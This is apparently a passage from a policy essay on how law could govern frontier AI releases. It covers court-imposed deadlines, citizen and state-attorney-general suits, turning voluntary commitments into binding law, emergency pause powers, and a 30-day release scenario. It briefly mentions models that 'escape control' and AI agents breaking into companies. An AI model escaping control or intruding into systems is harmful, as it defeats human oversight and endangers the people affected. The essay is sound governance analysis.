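Suppose a constitution requires the state to ensure by law that an independent tester examines every frontier model before release. If the legislature passes no such law, an association could sue, as in the Dutch and Swiss climate cases. The court would declare that the lack of a law breaches the right and set a deadline for passing one. Legislators would then choose the thresholds, the testers and the penalties.

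The court also needs a fallback in case the legislature misses the deadline. South Africa's Constitutional Court provided one in 2005, when it ruled that the country's marriage law wrongly excluded same-sex couples. It gave Parliament a year to correct the law and said that the court's own wording would apply automatically if Parliament failed to do so. Parliament's new law took effect one day before the deadline.

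Although judges can add two words to a marriage act, they can't set up a testing agency, so the obvious fallback for the testing duty is a ban on releasing new frontier models until the legislature passes a testing law. The ban would be harsh on developers, who aren't responsible for the legislature's delay, but it would give the industry a strong reason to lobby for the law instead of against it.

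The weakness of this combination is that a legislature can comply with the court's order by passing a feeble law. The court would then have to decide whether the tests it required were good enough, which takes expertise that judges lack. Federal courts in the United States don't order Congress to legislate, so this combination is more realistic in Europe or under a state constitution.

### A statute that lets citizens or states sue

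A legislature can also let outsiders enforce a statute in case the regulator won't. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and opt in to receive incident reports and audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Such a clause supplies part of the standing that someone with a bare right would lack, although federal judges would still require a concrete injury. The testing duty would greatly simplify the rest of the case, because the judge would only have to decide whether the model has a certificate, not whether it is dangerous.

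Congress could avoid the injury requirement by letting people sue in state courts, which can hear federal claims without applying the federal standing rules. If the developer moved the case to federal court and the judge there found no standing, the case would have to go back to state court. Congress could also let citizens sue on the government's behalf. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing, because the government has handed over part of its own claim. Under a similar AI law, an engineer could sue an employer that had released an untested model. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that False Claims Act suits by private people unconstitutionally give them the powers of a federal officer,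 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* may encourage other judges to agree.

Timing is the main weakness. Many American environmental laws require citizens to give 60 days' notice before they sue, so that officials can act first. If a developer announced a model 30 days before release, the model would be on the market before the notice period ended. The statute would need a much shorter notice period and would have to allow suits over planned releases as well as completed ones. Both changes would also make it easier for a company to use a weak case to delay a competitor.

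### From voluntary commitments to binding rules

*How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, compares two American attempts to make voluntary rules binding.

One attempt that largely worked began in 2013, when President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a cybersecurity framework. The institute published it in 2014, and Congress confirmed the institute's role that year but kept the framework voluntary. In 2016 officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, which required no new law. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework, and the White House budget office gave them 90 days to report how. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors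 also adopted the framework, and states such as Ohio and Utah gave companies that follow recognized standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches.

The other attempt, the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, failed. The administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code and hoped Congress would enact it. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the code, but nobody in Congress introduced it. Industry called the draft a burden on innovation, while privacy groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

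Liu attributes the difference to the executive's power to cut an agency's budget or drop a contractor, since it had no similar power over Facebook. Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because the government is a major buyer and developers value its contracts. That seems optimistic for the testing duty, because the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private companies, and a developer could sell the government a tested model while releasing an untested one to everyone else.

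State data breach laws may be a better template. A legislature could give developers a partial defense in court if their model had passed an independent test. Developers already face many lawsuits, so the defense would be useful to them, but a lenient test would protect a careless company from lawsuits by people it had harmed.

Europe started with a binding law and used its voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. Congress could do something similar with the White House accord. It could first require every large developer to hire an external auditor, as six companies have already promised to do, then require developers to submit the auditor's findings to an agency, and finally forbid a release until the agency has accepted them. In October 2026, Senator Schiff gave the best argument for the last step. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal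 Oversight*, he called the problem one of collective action, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind competitors that don't.

The last step, legislation, may never come, because a voluntary promise can persuade legislators that they needn't act. If they do act, the law may start from a low standard because companies helped write the promise. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* points to aviation, where voluntary practices turned into strict law over several decades. But aviation regulators learned a great deal from crashes and could try again after each one, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

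### Emergency powers with triggers and expiry dates

Congress can also decide in advance what the executive may do in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains a detailed version:

1. A licensed outside organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Only the very largest developers must hire such an organization.
2. The secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days.
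3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. Each order must explain how the developer can get it lifted. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Congress receives every order, plus a report twice a year.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. This limit might prevent a repeat of the June export controls, unless officials gave a different reason, such as Chinese espionage.

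Under a rival draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the commerce secretary would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge could do so only for a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is a fair criticism of a general safety law, but 50 casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe. The bigger obstacle is proving that the risk is near. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem because its definition of an imminent risk, one that is "present or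 impending," is also vague.

Clear powers would also help the industry. In August, five Senate Democrats complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for a statutory framework.

However, no trigger can make a reluctant official act. The FRONTIER Act allows the secretary to stop a dangerous model but doesn't require the secretary to do so. An overeager official could also avoid the safeguards, such as sending Congress a copy of any order, by phoning a developer and threatening to issue one.

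### Can only the executive respond in time?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that judges should uphold almost anything the government does in an emergency, as long as it has some rational basis. According to a Brennan Center critique, they reasoned that the executive makes mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they went further and claimed that Congress and the courts hardly constrain a modern president even in normal times. In their view, public opinion and the need to win elections restrain presidents instead.

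Critics doubt that this is enough. A review from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that voters may be able to spot an insincere president, but that this doesn't help if the president is sincere and badly mistaken. Such a president might shut down a harmless AI model, or refuse to stop a deadly one because the danger seemed like a hoax.

The critics' greatest fear is that an emergency will never end. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 stayed in force until 1945. American emergencies have been far milder, but they also last. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop them from continuing indefinitely. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have routinely done so. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has continued for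 more than four decades.

But legislatures don't always give in during a crisis. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and Parliament allowed 28. This is a counterexample to the usual complaint, described in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008), that laws passed in a panic give the executive unchecked power. Presidents also obey courts more often than *The Executive Unbound* implies. Truman returned the steel mills as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him, even though it was during the Korean War.

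The June 2026 export controls went roughly as Posner and Vermeule would predict. The executive acted within a day, no court ruled on whether the controls were legal, and they ended after negotiations and political criticism. But nobody outside the government could tell whether the emergency was real, which is what Posner and Vermeule's critics worry about.

Their argument also assumes that the executive knows more than anyone else. This is often true of terrorism, because intelligence agencies collect the information. With AI, the developer usually knows most about the model, and an official without good testers may act quickly on a guess. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for executive power over AI than over terrorism, at least until the government can test the models itself.

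In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a compromise. The president could act alone for a week or two, but the legislature would then have to keep approving the emergency by ever larger majorities. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and further extensions need 60 percent. Rising majorities would work well for sweeping powers over a whole industry. They are less suitable for a ban on one model, because a minority of legislators could put a dangerous model back on the market by voting no. A court hearing and a published finding seem safer for that kind of ban.

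### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI suggest preparing for an emergency without giving the executive much more power. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

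The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend. If a measure has even a five percent chance of helping with such a large change, they argue, its cost to taxpayers hardly matters. They worry much more about costs to innovation, so they choose measures that developers would barely notice:

- confidential reports to the government, which under Biden's proposed rule would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months
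- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken
- a legal basis and more money for CAISI, whose British counterpart receives about ten times as much funding
- better security against the theft of models
- a reserve of private experts whom the government can call on in an emergency

Winter and Bullock also favor rules that take effect only after a specified event. Another LawAI proposal would delay a regulation until an AI system can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. In one example, the system would need an error rate of at most 1 percent and a cost of at most $10,000 per model. The proposal concedes that a hostile administration could refuse to declare that such a system exists. It also ties the start of the law to the cost of compliance, which may have little to do with the danger. A better trigger for the testing duty would be a model's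 ability to do something dangerous, such as giving an untrained person real help in making a pathogen.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions in a law as the technology changes. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make the release of frontier AI depend on government testing, would give the agency less power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval gives elected members more control, but it also causes the delay that an updatable definition is supposed to avoid.

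Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be punishing the company with the kind of powers a government would want in a real emergency. A government that is very good at testing models is much less threatening to its citizens than one that can seize the models.

This worry is sensible, but even if CAISI's testers were excellent and found that a model would help terrorists kill thousands of people, without legal authority to stop the release the agency could only publish a warning or telephone the company. Congress might then pass a law, but Winter and Bullock themselves note that it rarely does, with only 27 bills becoming law in 2023. Their essay came out in April 2026, before AI agents broke into real companies. By August, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of US policy work, was calling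 for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. A narrow power to pause one model, with an expiry date and a hearing, would fill most of this gap in authority without giving officials control of the industry.

### A dangerous model and 30 days' notice

Suppose an American developer announces that it will release a new model in 30 days. The developer's own tests suggest that the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen that kills thousands. The developer believes its safeguards will block requests for such help, but outside experts are unsure.

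| Instrument | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | Someone sues | The release probably goes ahead | Judges may still be deciding who can sue |
| Statute that Congress has yet to pass | Members announce bills | The release is legal | A law may exist, but probably no trained testers |
| Testing duty already in force | Release without a certificate is illegal | No release unless the tester is satisfied | The model has a license, or the refusal is in court |
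| Executive action alone | Officials call the company or send it an export-control letter | A delay is likely, on doubtful legal grounds | The policy may have changed, or the model may be out |
| Best combination | The agency pauses the release | The pause holds while testers work | A licensing decision has replaced the pause |

A plaintiff with only a constitutional right would be better off than Tamlyn Hunt was, because the company has admitted the danger. A judge could in principle block the release within days, although the court in Hunt's case took about four months just to decide that Hunt lacked standing. But if the right binds only the state, the judge would have to order officials to act, and they might have no statutory power to stop the company.

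Congress can move quickly when it is frightened. In 2008 it passed a bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one, but by then everybody could see the financial crisis. A company's warning about its own model would probably not prompt such quick action, particularly if the company also said its safeguards worked.

If the testing duty were already law, the company would have to delay the release until a tester was satisfied. But much would depend on the details. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, the company could release the model by day 60 if an understaffed National Security Agency missed its deadline.

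The president could probably get a delay without a new law, through a request or an export-control letter like those of June 2026. But the voluntary review program selects models by their hacking ability, so this model might not be selected. The company could also respond to an export letter by offering the model only to verified Americans, and the terrorist might be one of them.

The best combination puts the testing duty in a statute and adds trained government testers, a short emergency power, and a right for states to sue. On day 1, the commerce secretary issues a provisional order that stops the model's release, bars the company from publishing the weights, and limits internal use. Testers who already know the developer's systems begin work that day. By day 30, the company has had a hearing and the testers know whether the safeguards fail easily. The order expires on day 45, but the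 company still needs a certificate, so the government does not have to keep proving an emergency. With emergency orders alone, the government would need a final order and three renewals to cover the whole year, with a new finding each time.

If the president wants the model released and the secretary does nothing, a state attorney general can ask a court to enforce the statute. The judge has to decide only whether the model has a certificate. The president could still press the agency to grant the certificate, so the law should require the agency to publish the tester's report before granting it. A constitutional right adds little to this plan in the United States, but in a country whose courts enforce positive obligations, it could make the testing law harder to repeal.

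By day 365 the agency might have licensed the model with stronger safeguards, or refused a license and be defending the refusal in court. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, patients and researchers would have waited months for a useful tool. If someone had stolen the weights on day 10, or a foreign laboratory had published a similar model, none of these measures would have kept such a model from the people most likely to misuse it.
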